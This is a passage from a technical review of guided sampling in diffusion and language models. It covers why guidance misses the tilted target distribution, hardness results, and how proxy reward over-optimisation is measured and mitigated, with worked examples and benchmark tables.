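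At q = 0.01%, best-of-n would take about 26 hours per request. Resampling can help if the wanted feature develops gradually, so that some particles are closer to it than others. If the score is differentiable and its gradient passes the earlier checks, gradient guidance with a few particles is worth trying. Otherwise, changing the prompt or fine-tuning the generator is likely to be more practical.

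The number of runs available for each output can also determine which method to use. With only one run, there is nothing to select from, which leaves gradient guidance or a fine-tuned model. With two, best-of-2 is safer than resampling. When the guide is slower than the generator, the number of guide calls matters most. A low λ or separate runs are better for producing several different outputs, since particles from a single strongly steered run are likely to share an ancestor.

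## Why guided samples miss the intended distribution

Guided samples can miss the tilted distribution even if the classifier's gradient and the diffusion model's score functions are exact, because the usual guidance formulas only approximate the guidance term needed to sample from that distribution.

### Scaling the gradient is not sharpening the target

The stated target at scale s is p(x) · p(y|x)ˢ, where x is a finished image. To reach it, the sampler has to know how much extra weight the target gives to the current noisy image xₙ. That depends on the clean images x₀ that could lie under the noise:

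correct weight = E[p(y|x₀)ˢ | xₙ]

weight under scaled guidance = p(y|xₙ)ˢ = (E[p(y|x₀) | xₙ])ˢ

The correct rule takes the power first and then averages, while scaled guidance averages first. They agree at s = 1.

Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to become a clear corgi or clearly something else. The classifier's corgi probability for the finished image will be 1 or 0, and raising either to the power s changes nothing, so the correct weight for the noisy image is their average, 1/2, for every s. Scaled guidance instead uses (1/2)ˢ, which is about 0.001 at s = 10. At that scale, its gradient is also ten times too strong.

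*What does guidance do?* (2024) analyses this kind of yes-or-no case and finds that, as guidance strength rises, samples crowd toward points far from the other class and their variety falls toward zero. A strongly guided sampler would therefore tend to produce the corgis least like other dogs, although the target distribution gives those corgis no extra weight.

*Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) expresses the gap with a Rényi divergence R, a relative of KL divergence. In the notation used here,

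log E[p(y|x₀)ˢ | xₙ] = s · log p(y|xₙ) + (s − 1) · R

where R measures how much learning the label would change the distribution of clean images under the noise. In the corgi example R = log 2, so the right-hand side is log(1/2) for every s. Scaled guidance leaves out the gradient of R. This gradient is close to zero when the noise hides everything and when it hides nothing, so most of the error arises in between.

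The earlier one-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. The base distribution has mean 0 and variance 1, and the classifier's log-probability peaks at 2. With infinitely small steps and exact gradients, a sampler that adds fresh noise ends with mean 2(1 − 2⁻ˢ) and variance (1 − 2¹⁻²ˢ)/(2s − 1). A sampler that adds no fresh noise, such as DDIM, ends with variance 2⁻ˢ. Each table cell gives the mean, then the variance.

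| Scale s | Target | With fresh noise | Without fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.50, 0.25 | 1.75, 0.19 | 2.00, 0.13 |
| 10 | 1.82, 0.09 | 2.00, 0.05 | 2.35, 0.001 |

At s = 10, the noise-free sampler goes past the classifier's peak and loses 99.9% of the variance. It overshoots because the correct classifier for noisy inputs peaks at 2/√ᾱₙ, which is always above 2.

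*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) recounts Bradley and Nakkiran's 2024 proof that guided samplers with fresh noise produce a different distribution from those without it, and that neither produces the tilted distribution. The paper also notes that developers routinely train a single network to imitate a guided sampler, and that network then reproduces the distortion.

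The problem also affects masked diffusion models, which generate sequences of tokens by filling in blanks. In *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025), the sampled distribution differed from the tilted one at every guidance strength above zero. Guidance had little effect at a strength of 1, and by 15 the samples nearly matched the distribution the theory predicts for infinite strength.

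### Estimating the value function from too few samples

Guidance with a reward model has a further problem, which appears even at λ = 1. Exact steering follows the gradient of the logarithm of the value function,

V(xₜ) = E[exp(λ · r(x₀)) | xₜ]

Many samplers estimate it by drawing k possible clean images from the current noisy one and averaging their exponentiated scores:

V̂(xₜ) = (1/k) · Σ exp(λ · r(x₀⁽ⁱ⁾))

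Each draw takes extra computation, so k is usually small and often 1. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, worked out how a small k affects the samples.

V̂ is correct on average, but the sampler uses the gradient of log V̂, which is biased because the log of an average is not the average of the logs. With k = 1, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves λ · r(x₀), so the sampler follows the gradient of the average score instead of the average exponentiated score. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the random errors average out as the steps shrink, but the bias remains.

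They solved one case completely. The base is a bell curve with variance v, and the reward is r(x) = −(x − a)², which peaks at a. Exact tilting moves the mean a fraction 2λv/(1 + 2λv) of the way to the peak and leaves a fraction 1/(1 + 2λv) of the variance. With one sample, the mean moves by

√(πλv) · exp(−λv) · erfi(√(λv))

of the distance, where erfi is a standard special function (the imaginary error function), and the remaining share of the variance is exp(−2λv).

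| λv | Mean moved, exact | Mean moved, one sample | Variance left, exact | Variance left, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.26 | 0.14 | 0.002 |

Once λv exceeds about 0.85, the mean of the samples lies beyond the peak. At λv = 3, it is further from the peak than the exact method's mean, and the samples barely vary. The reward here is a parabola with no flaws to exploit, so over-optimisation can occur even without a flawed neural network as the guide.

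The exact value function gives most weight to the endings that score well. These lie near the peak, where the parabola is nearly flat, so the exact push is gentle. A single random ending usually lies further down the slope, where the parabola is steeper, so it gives a stronger push.

The shortcut used by universal guidance and FreeDoM, predicting the clean image, has the same bias in this example. With a Gaussian base and a quadratic reward, the reward of the average clean image differs from the average reward only by a constant, so their gradients are the same. In *ReGuidance*, Karan, Shah and Chen (2025) also prove that a popular method based on this shortcut misses the target distribution even when the base is a standard Gaussian.

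Flow map reward guidance follows the unguided sampler deterministically to its endpoint and scores that image. This avoids the overshoot but not the collapse. At λ = v = 1, Dandapanthula and Boffi's formulas for this method give a mean 96% of the way to the peak and only 0.2% of the variance.

Drawing more samples improves the estimate slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that each output of the k-sample method lies within a constant times √(log k) of the matching output of the one-sample method. Doubling this bound requires raising k to the fourth power, for example from 8 to 4,096. The bound limits how fast the estimate can improve but doesn't determine how many samples a given task needs. In a two-dimensional test with λv = 1.5, the generated samples still clustered much too tightly even with larger k.

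Exact steering also requires a particular amount of fresh noise, enough to make the finished image independent of the starting noise. This amount becomes infinite at the start of sampling, so every practical sampler adds less and misses the exact target. By itself, adding too little noise moves the mean too little and leaves too much variance, which partly offsets the bias of the one-sample estimate.

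### Damping the reward

For a bell curve with equal variance in every direction, the one-sample push is too strong by a factor that has a simple formula. Dandapanthula and Boffi divide it out by replacing λ with

λₜ = λ / (1 + 2λcₜ), where cₜ = v · t² / (t² + (1 − t)² · v)

Here t is the share of noise in the image, as in the earlier section on flow models, and cₜ is the variance of the clean image given xₜ. With λ = v = 1, the strength starts at 1/3 under pure noise, reaches 1/2 halfway and ends at 1. In the bell-curve case, this damping schedule recovers the tilted distribution exactly, which a constant lower strength can't do, and it requires no extra samples.

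Real images have no single variance v, so users have to tune v. In tests on mixtures of two bell curves, damping restored a realistic spread when the curves were tilted, unequally weighted or off-centre. Damping only partly corrected the bunching when the reward had two peaks.

Dandapanthula and Boffi also tried damping on FLUX.1-dev. One reward was for brightness in the top right of the picture. Ordinary guidance raised it by removing the welder the prompt asked for, while damped guidance kept the welder and still scored high. With a reward for blueness, ordinary guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur, but damped guidance kept the fur orange and turned the sweater and background blue.

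These images are suggestive, but there are only four per setting and no human ratings. It is also unclear how much the schedule itself contributed. Most of the damped runs used λ = 100 and v = 0.01, for which the formula gives a nearly constant strength of 33 to 34 while the image is at least half noise. Guidance acted on only five of the 28 steps, starting near the beginning, so damping may have differed little from a constant strength of 33, which is weaker than the 50 or 100 used in the ordinary runs. In one market scene, however, the damped strength was about 67 and the ordinary strength 50, so weaker steering can't explain why the damped picture looked better.

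### Choosing between distant modes

Many distributions have several modes, or separate clusters of likely outputs, such as pictures of the same scene with different layouts. Exact tilting moves probability from low-scoring modes to high-scoring ones, however far apart they are. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that guidance from a few samples can fail to move probability this way.

Their example has two equally likely bell curves, one centred on μ and the other on −μ. The reward is −R for negative numbers and zero otherwise. The probability of ending on the correct side is

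- 1/(1 + exp(−λR)) under the tilted distribution
- 1/2 under guidance with any finite number of samples k
- 1 − 2⁻ⁿ if best-of-n chooses among n guided runs.

Guidance has no effect here because the reward is flat on both sides of zero. Its gradient is zero at almost every point, so the sampled endings contribute nothing to the guidance. Best-of-n still works because it needs no gradient. In a simulation with λR = 5, guided samples ended on the correct side 50.2% of the time, compared with 74.0% for best-of-2 and 99.6% for best-of-8. The tilted distribution gives 99.3%.

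Best-of-n also samples from a different distribution than the tilted one. At λR = 1, the correct side has 73% of the probability under the tilted distribution but 94% under best-of-4.

A smooth reward does provide a gradient, and in a second simulation it drew more samples into the better mode. But once an image starts to settle into one mode, nearly all the final images sampled from it lie in that mode, so the gradient contains almost no information about the other modes. In a two-dimensional test on a checkerboard, the reward favoured the squares near one point. The samples should have had a total variance of 0.46, but it was 1.93 with one sample per step and 1.40 with eight, because too many outputs stayed in distant squares. Guidance can therefore leave the whole distribution too wide even when it makes each cluster too narrow.

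A test with a more practical goal used FLUX.1-dev to generate a diner with a legible neon sign reading "ECLIPSE". Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, guided the generation by judging whether the sign was clear. The table gives the average probability it gave to "yes" over 20 images per method.

| Method | One image | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
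| Guidance, one sample | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Guidance, eight samples | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Damped guidance, one sample | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

Ordinary guidance lowered the score it should have raised. This looks more like a failure of the gradient than reward hacking, the term Dandapanthula and Boffi use, because hacking would normally raise the guide's score. With 16 candidates, all four methods did about equally well, given the uncertainty in the figures. Unguided sampling was the fastest, at 7 to 15 seconds per image, compared with 11 to 23 for guidance with one sample and 37 to 76 with eight.

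### Following the average score on purpose

Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Steepest Guidance*, respond to the bias by giving up on the logarithm. Their method follows the gradient of the average final score, E[r(x₀) | xₜ]. They estimate it by multiplying the score of each sampled ending by the gradient of that ending's log-probability:

push ∝ (1/k) · Σ r(x₀⁽ⁱ⁾) · ∇ log p(x₀⁽ⁱ⁾ | xₜ)

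This estimate is correct on average for any k, as long as the endings come from the right distribution. It doesn't need the reward's gradient, so it works with the step reward on which the other method failed. With two bell curves centered at −3 and 3 and a reward of 10 for positive numbers, it found the correct mode.

The samples still did not match the tilted distribution, as expected, because for a smooth reward this push is on average the same as the biased one-sample push. In the earlier bell-curve example at λv = 1, with a sampler that adds fresh noise, it would move the mean 86% of the way to the peak and leave 25% of the variance, whereas exact tilting would move the mean 67% of the way and leave 33% of the variance. A regularised version, which adds more noise and a pull back toward the base model, came close to the target in the two-mode test.

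When ImageReward guided the image model FLUX.1-dev, the plain method raised the average score from 0.05 to 1.66. A method that estimates the exact guidance from a few samples reached 0.45, and one that selects among candidates during sampling reached 0.92. These are the guide's own scores for 32 images of one prompt, "A portrait photo of a golden-yellow lion". They show that the plain method optimises the guide's score well, but not that it samples from the intended distribution.

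### When no fast method can exist

Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* that, for some generators, no practical amount of computation is enough to overcome poor estimates. They study posterior sampling, or drawing from p(x|y) when y is an incomplete, noisy measurement of x, such as a partly hidden photograph. Classifier guidance at s = 1 has the same target. In their setting, the "classifier" p(y|x) is a known formula, so it has no errors.

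The proof relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to invert. Much of cryptography assumes that they exist. Gupta and colleagues construct a generator whose outputs contain a random secret followed by the function's value for that secret. Such an output is easy to produce by picking a secret and then computing the value. But if a user supplies the value and asks for a matching output, a correct sample would reveal a secret that produces this value, so a fast sampler could be used to invert the function.

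A diffusion model must also be able to represent this distribution, or the result would not apply to diffusion models. Gupta and colleagues therefore encode the function's value in the fine spacing of the numbers. Heavy noise erases this detail, so the score function is easy to compute, and under light noise a network can read the value from the spacing. The resulting generator draws unguided samples quickly.

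If one-way functions exist, every method for this task takes time that grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. If some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, the sampling time grows exponentially with the number of measurements. In that case, rejection sampling, which draws from the base model and keeps only outputs that match the measurements, is close to the best possible method.

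Particle methods can also miss the intended distribution. *Simple Approximation and Derivative Free Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models* (2026) reweights and resamples guided samples to bring them closer to the tilted distribution. This kind of correction is exact with infinitely many particles, but Gupta and colleagues' result implies that a good approximation can require an impractically large number.

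### Easy and hard rewards

The shape of the reward also matters. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) assumes that the generator's score function sₙ is exact and studies which rewards allow fast sampling from the tilted distribution.

Linear rewards, r(x) = b · x, are always easy. The tilted distribution's score function at each noise level is

b/√ᾱₙ + sₙ(xₙ + (1 − ᾱₙ) · b/√ᾱₙ)

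so the sampler only has to evaluate the frozen network at a shifted point and add a constant. No estimate of the future is necessary. But the shift can be large. At ᾱₙ = 0.01 it is 9.9 times b, and a network may be inaccurate so far from its training inputs.

McDonald and Bartlett (2026), in *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, encountered this problem with data made of −1s and 1s. For such data, the exact denoiser of a linearly tilted distribution is the base denoiser at a shifted and rescaled input. Ordinary training doesn't cover those inputs, so they randomly rescale the data during training, which lets one network handle many tilts without further fine-tuning. A model already trained in the usual way has not been trained on rescaled data.

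Quadratic rewards can be easy or hard. A positive one, such as r(x) = z²/2, where z is a weighted sum of the values in x, rewards outputs for being extreme in some direction. The identity

exp(z²/2) = average of exp(g · z) over a standard Gaussian g

turns this tilt into a mixture of linear ones. The sampler can draw a suitable g and then sample from the corresponding linear tilt. This is fast if the reward depends on only a few directions, since the running time grows exponentially with their number.

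A negative quadratic reward, such as −z², favours outputs near a target value, and sampling from the resulting tilted distribution can be hard even when the reward depends on only one direction. Moitra and colleagues prove this with the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 can, because 1 + 2 = 3, but no known method quickly solves the problem for every long list. Suppose the base model gives each number a random plus or minus sign, and the reward is a large negative multiple of the squared total. If an equal split exists, the tilted distribution puts more than 99% of its probability on such splits, so a fast sampler would solve the partition problem.

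This proof allows the reward's coefficients to be exponentially large. Moitra and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out a method whose running time grows moderately with the size of the coefficients, although they think such a method is unlikely to exist.

Dandapanthula and Boffi's bell-curve example also uses a negative quadratic reward, but it has an exact solution. Its base distribution has a single mode, whereas a partition problem with 100 numbers has 2¹⁰⁰ separate points to search.

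*The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) extends the easy class to convex rewards that depend on a few directions. Its method builds an upper bound on the reward from a combination of linear tilts, draws samples from that combination and rejects some of them. The combination may need (1 + 4LR)ᵏ tilts, where L limits the reward's steepness, R limits the size of its inputs and k is now the number of directions. With LR = 5, this is 441 tilts for two directions and about 17 trillion for ten.

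The same paper shows that changing the target can make a hard problem easy. If Wasserstein distance replaces KL divergence as the measure of closeness to the base, the best method moves each output toward a higher reward, with a penalty for the distance moved. This is easy for concave rewards, including negative quadratics.

But the new target may be less useful. One of the paper's examples has two bell curves, centred at −2 and 2, and a reward that peaks at 2. The KL target leaves about 11% of the probability in the left-hand curve and moves the rest to the right-hand one. The Wasserstein target moves the centre of the left-hand curve to 0, where the base model rarely generates samples. With images, this could produce a blend of two realistic pictures.

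### What worst-case hardness means in practice

A worst-case result rules out a fast method that samples from the tilted distribution for every generator and reward. Any guarantee for a fast method therefore has to assume something about the data, the reward or the meaning of "close". The result doesn't show that ordinary tasks, such as generating pictures of corgis or polite sentences, are hard. Image models aren't trained on encrypted secrets, as the hard cases would require, and rejection sampling is practical when acceptable outputs aren't too rare.

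Ordinary image tasks can be difficult too. Karan and colleagues studied inpainting, in which a model fills in a hidden box. Existing methods do this very well for faces, which resemble each other. On more varied pictures, they fail once the box covers more than about half the width and height. Their outputs agree with the visible part, so the reward is high, but the filled-in part looks unrealistic. This shows that a high score can be much easier to reach than a plausible sample from the target, though it doesn't prove computational hardness, since a better algorithm might succeed.

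### Guarantees for exact guidance

Guidance can raise the expected reward even when its samples miss the tilted distribution. Jiao and colleagues consider exact guidance, which follows the gradient of log E[r(x₀) | xₙ], multiplied by a scale w, where r is any positive reward. They prove that in the limit of small steps, the expected final reward from any starting noise is at least as high as without guidance. The gain is w times an average of terms, each a positive reward times the squared length of the gradient, so it can't be negative.

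If the reward is the classifier's probability, this procedure is ordinary classifier guidance of an unconditional model. The theorem then guarantees that guidance at any positive scale gives a higher average classifier probability than unguided sampling, provided the classifier is correct at every noise level. It doesn't imply that w = 10 gives a higher average than w = 5, or that the samples stay varied.

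Under the theorem, classifier-free guidance instead lowers the average of 1/p(y|x), the reciprocal of the classifier's probability. This average depends mostly on the worst outputs, because a probability of 0.01 contributes 100 and a probability of 0.5 contributes only 2. It can therefore improve while the average probability gets worse. For example, replacing two images with probabilities of 0.01 and 1 with two images at 0.4 lowers the average reciprocal from 50.5 to 2.5, but also lowers the average probability from about 0.5 to 0.4.

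Takakura and colleagues also bound how far guidance moves samples from the base distribution. With their exact guidance at strength λ, the expected score rises by λΓ, where Γ depends on the size of the gradients during sampling, and the KL divergence from the base is at most λ²Γ/2. If a user wants to maximise the score minus 1/η times the KL divergence, the net gain is therefore at least λΓ · (1 − λ/(2η)), which is nonnegative when λ ≤ 2η. Their regularised version also approaches the tilted distribution as λ grows with η fixed, but only under strong assumptions about how easily random noise carries samples between modes.

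Karan and colleagues try to improve a particular output rather than sample from the tilted distribution. Their method takes a candidate picture, runs the noise-free sampler backwards to find the starting noise that would produce it, and then runs guidance from that noise. On ImageNet pictures with large hidden boxes, this improved realism and agreement with the original picture. They prove that the method improves reward and realism for two kinds of Gaussian mixture. The proof also implies that the quality of the result depends heavily on the starting noise, which standard guidance picks at random.

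## Setting the strength: when higher scores mean worse outputs

Even a sampler that draws exactly from the tilted distribution can produce bad outputs, because that distribution favours outputs the guide scores highly, and every guide's scores contain errors. A higher score usually means a better output when steering is gentle, but under strong steering the score can keep rising while the outputs get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. Choosing the steering strength is largely a matter of keeping it below the level where this begins.

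### The winner's curse

Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n to an auction in which each bidder estimates what an item is worth and the highest estimate wins. That estimate is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay, which economists call the winner's curse. Best-of-n likewise selects a candidate partly for its quality and partly for how much the guide's score overstates that quality.

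Selecting for a high score can improve the outputs even when the score overstates their quality. Suppose the guide's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. The candidate with the highest score out of 100 then scores 3.5 on average, while its true quality averages 1.8. That is still well above the average quality of 0, and choosing from more candidates would raise it further. Quality falls only if the guide's worst errors are concentrated among its highest scores.

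Now suppose the guide is right about almost everything. True quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score equals it, except that one base output in 1,000 is a glitch with a true quality of 0 and the top score of 1. Best-of-n returns a glitch whenever one turns up among the candidates. The chance that none does is 0.999ⁿ, and the best of n ordinary outputs has an average quality of n/(n + 1), so the expected true quality is

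0.999ⁿ · n/(n + 1)

| Candidates n | Average score | Average true quality | Share of glitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.0% |
| 31 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 63.2% |

True quality peaks at n = 31 candidates. Increasing n to 1,000 adds 0.03 to the score but removes more than half of the true quality. If glitches make up a share g of the base outputs, the best n is about 1/√g, so making glitches 100 times rarer raises the best n only tenfold.

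The tilted distribution is more sensitive than best-of-n to the size of an error. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so its results would not change if the guide gave glitches a score of 2 instead of 1. Under tilting with λ = 10, the same change would raise the share of glitches from 1% to 99.5%.

### Four possible curves

Khalaf and colleagues derive four possible shapes for the expected true reward as n rises, one of which is a rise followed by a fall. They treat the true reward as a function of u, the percentile of an output's score among the base outputs. Under best-of-n, u has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, as in the earlier KL calculation. If the true reward changes direction at most once as u rises, the expected true reward also changes direction at most once as n rises. The shape depends on how the true reward behaves at the two ends of the guide's scale.

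| Among the lowest scores, true reward | Among the highest scores, true reward | As steering gets stronger, true reward |
|---|---|---|
| rises with the score | rises with the score | keeps improving |
| rises with the score | falls with the score | improves, then declines (reward hacking) |
| falls with the score | rises with the score | declines, then improves ("reward grokking") |
| falls with the score | falls with the score | declines from the start |

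The turn can also fall below n = 1, in which case a user sees only what comes after it.

The paper's claim that the curve turns at most once for any bounded true reward is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the lowest 37% of scores, 0 from there to the 99th percentile, 1 up to the 99.99th, and 0 above that. The expected true reward under best-of-n is then 0.38 at n = 1, 0.06 at n = 5, 0.94 at n = 500 and almost 0 at n = 100,000. This example is contrived, but it shows that the curve can fall, recover and fall again.

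### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues call the strength at the peak the hacking threshold. For best-of-n, it is the n that solves

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n · log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

where r(u) is the true reward at percentile u. The left side is the slope of the expected true reward as n changes. In the glitch example the equation reduces to n(n + 1) ≈ 1,000, which gives n ≈ 31.

For the tilted distribution, the slope of the average true reward as λ changes equals the covariance between true reward and score among the steered outputs. Increasing λ therefore helps as long as higher-scoring steered outputs still tend to be better. Khalaf and colleagues use the same condition for soft best-of-n, with percentiles as scores.

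Their algorithm, HedgeTune, solves these equations numerically. It takes a batch of outputs that have both a guide score and a true-reward score, converts the guide scores to percentiles, and searches for the strength at which the slope is zero. It reweights the same batch for each strength, so it needs no new samples. However, it does need true-reward scores, and people use a guide because they lack these. Khalaf and colleagues suggest collecting them once, for calibration, from a language model judge or from a reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use.

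The batch also has to include examples of the guide's errors. If someone rates 200 random outputs in the glitch example, there is an 82% chance that none of them is a glitch. In that case, the algorithm's result would be that more candidates always help. Rating winners from large best-of-n runs is a better use of the same effort, since 63% of the winners at n = 1,000 are glitches.

Best-of-Poisson, another method from the same paper, makes the strength continuously adjustable. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. When the scores are percentiles, its KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilted distribution with the same average score.

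### Measurements on language models

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton set the pattern for measuring over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). People can't rate outputs at every strength, so a fixed "gold" reward model stands in for them. Researchers train smaller proxy models on the gold model's preference labels, then steer with a proxy. As they increase the strength, the gold score rises and then falls. In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking without eliminating it. More recently, theorists have tried to explain when the gold score starts to fall and how to avoid it.

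Khalaf and colleagues used the gold-model method to test their thresholds. They scored responses to 800 prompts, with 12,600 responses per prompt from a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. Their proxies had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with 25% label noise in some runs to imitate disagreement between annotators. When the gold score rose and then fell, stopping at the threshold preserved the gain. When a proxy always conflicted with the gold model, the best strength was zero.

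A more controlled test used 60,000 responses to one prompt and a proxy made wrong only about the top-scoring ones, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true score. With about 50 or more candidates and errors in the top 5%, soft best-of-n at its best λ achieved a 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

### Coverage and the cost of more candidates

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any method can do with an imperfect guide. Their answer depends on two quantities. One is ε², the guide's mean squared error on the base model's outputs. The other is coverage, which measures how readily the base model produces the outputs one would like. If π is the distribution one would like to sample from, its coverage coefficient is

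C = E_π[π(x) / p(x)]

A small C means good coverage. If π is the base model restricted to the acceptable share q of its outputs, then C = 1/q.

Huang and colleagues prove that for any method, there are cases in which the expected true reward is at least ¼ · √(C · ε²) below π's. With q = 1% and ε = 0.01, that loss is 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. More computation can't remove it, because the guide doesn't contain the missing information.

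Best-of-n can lose more. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on its shortfall is

C/n + √(n · ε²)

The term C/n accounts for the risk that no candidate is good, and it shrinks as n grows. The other term grows without limit because best-of-n can make an output up to n times as probable, which can raise the mean squared error among its outputs to n · ε².

The same n must therefore be large enough to find good outputs and small enough to avoid the guide's errors. Even with the best n, the worst-case shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3) instead of ε. For ε = 0.001, this is 0.01 instead of 0.001, before constants. Best-of-n does better if π makes no output much more probable than the base model does. Questions with right and wrong answers meet this condition, because π can spread its probability over the correct answers in the same proportions as the base model.

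### A pessimistic rule

Huang and colleagues propose to replace the exponential in the tilted distribution with a straight line:

p(x) · max(0, (r(x) − c) / β)

The constant c makes the probabilities add to one. Outputs that score below c never appear, and above c the weight grows linearly with the score. A smaller β means stronger steering. This distribution maximises the average score minus β times the χ² divergence, ½ · E_p[(q(x)/p(x) − 1)²], where q is the steered distribution. The χ² divergence penalises large increases in an output's probability more heavily than KL divergence does. Huang and colleagues call the rule pessimistic because it treats high scores on rare outputs as unreliable.

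In the first section's dog example, exponential tilting at λ = 3 raised the glitch's share of outputs from one in 1,000 to about 60%. With β = 0.2, the pessimistic rule puts nearly 99% of the probability on the corgi at the beach, the best ordinary picture, and 1.4% on the glitch.

To sample from this distribution, the algorithm draws n candidates, uses their scores to estimate c, and then accepts or rejects candidates at random with probabilities proportional to their weights. It needs roughly 1/β candidates, while rejection sampling from the exponential version needs a number that grows exponentially in 1/β. Up to constants, the shortfall is at most

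√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β

for every n above that minimum. If β = ε/√C, the three terms are equal, and the rule comes within a constant factor of the best that any method can guarantee.

Adding candidates can't push the true reward below this floor, but the reward can still fall toward the floor if it starts out higher. Users also don't know C or ε, so they have to tune β, just as they have to tune n under best-of-n.

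Huang and colleagues tested the rule on Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with four reward models as guides and 8,192 candidates per question. GSM8K consists of primary-school maths problems and MATH of much harder ones. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the unsteered model.

| Guide (parameters) | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
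|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The pessimistic rule clearly helped with the smallest guide on GSM8K, where best-of-n was worse than no steering. Most of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule because it used its best β, while best-of-n used a fixed n of 8,192. Changing the guide generally made a bigger difference than changing the selection rule.

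### Optimising the starting noise of an image

Over-optimisation is easiest to see in pictures, especially when a method searches harder than best-of-n can. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) optimises the random noise from which a diffusion sampler makes a picture. In each round, the method, DNO, runs the sampler to the end and scores the finished picture, rather than the blurred guess used in clean-image prediction. It then backpropagates the score through every sampling step to the noise and adjusts the noise for the next round.

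Optimising each picture against a score is slow but powerful. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, three minutes of optimisation per picture raised an aesthetics predictor's score from 5.37 to 7.20, while ten minutes of best-of-n reached 6.53. But the pictures can stop matching the prompt. When Tang and colleagues asked for a "black duck" and optimised for brightness, the duck was white after 50 rounds.

One explanation is that optimisation makes the starting noise unlike the random draws the network learned from, so the network can make large errors on it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from a vector of 16,384 random numbers, whose Euclidean length is almost always within 3 of 128. The all-zero vector has the highest probability density, but random draws never come near it.

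Tang and colleagues' remedy is to penalise improbable noise. They divide the numbers into pairs and check whether the pairs average roughly zero and have the covariance of independent standard draws. Known inequalities bound the probability of any deviation. For example, if the 8,192 pairs averaged 0.1 away from zero, the bound would be about 3 in a billion. The method then maximises the reward plus γ times the logarithm of these bounds, averaged over random reshufflings of the noise so that the checks don't miss patterns because of how the numbers are ordered.

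The penalty slowed optimisation slightly, but at the same brightness or darkness, the animals were more likely to keep the colour in the prompt. The effect was weaker for reward models trained on human preferences. When the aesthetics predictor was the guide, the penalty prevented the drop in HPS v2 and PickScore scores that occurred without it.

### Staying close in image space

*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh et al., 2025) reports that noise optimisation still often produces oversaturated, high-contrast or unnatural pictures. For the prompt "generate an image of a fly", direct noise optimisation (DNO) got a high aesthetics score with a picture that showed no fly. When the reward was darkness, DNO's pictures turned almost completely black, and a white cat specified in the prompt disappeared.

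They argue that constraints on the noise are not enough, because a tiny change to the starting noise can produce a very different picture. This objection applies to penalising distance from the original noise, whereas Tang and colleagues penalise noise that does not look random. Their approach has a similar problem, because an optimiser can search an enormous number of ordinary-looking noise vectors, and some of them may lead to pictures that the model would almost never produce by chance.

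MIRA therefore penalises changes in the distribution of pictures. The KL divergence between the pictures from the original noise z₀ and those from the optimised noise z is too hard to compute, so Zhai and colleagues use a substitute built from the generator's score function s:

Σₜ σₜ² · (‖s(xₜ | z₀)‖² − ‖s(xₜ | z)‖²)

where σₜ² is the noise variance at step t. This is a rough stand-in, because it can be negative and a KL divergence can't. In their tests it nevertheless kept the pictures close to the base model's. On a measure of distance between sets of images, MIRA's pictures were 0.063 from those of unsteered Stable Diffusion 1.5, and DNO's were 0.281.

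People preferred the result even though its aesthetics scores were lower. The table shows how often participants in three studies chose MIRA's picture.

| Generator | Guide | Opponent | MIRA preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Aesthetics predictor | DNO | 80.30% |
| SDXL | HPS v2 | DNO | 55.75% |
| SDXL-Turbo | HPS v2 | ReNO, another noise optimiser | 63.35% |

The large lead on Stable Diffusion 1.5 may be due as much to DNO's strength setting as to the penalty. Both methods ran for 50 rounds, and DNO might have done better if it had stopped earlier.

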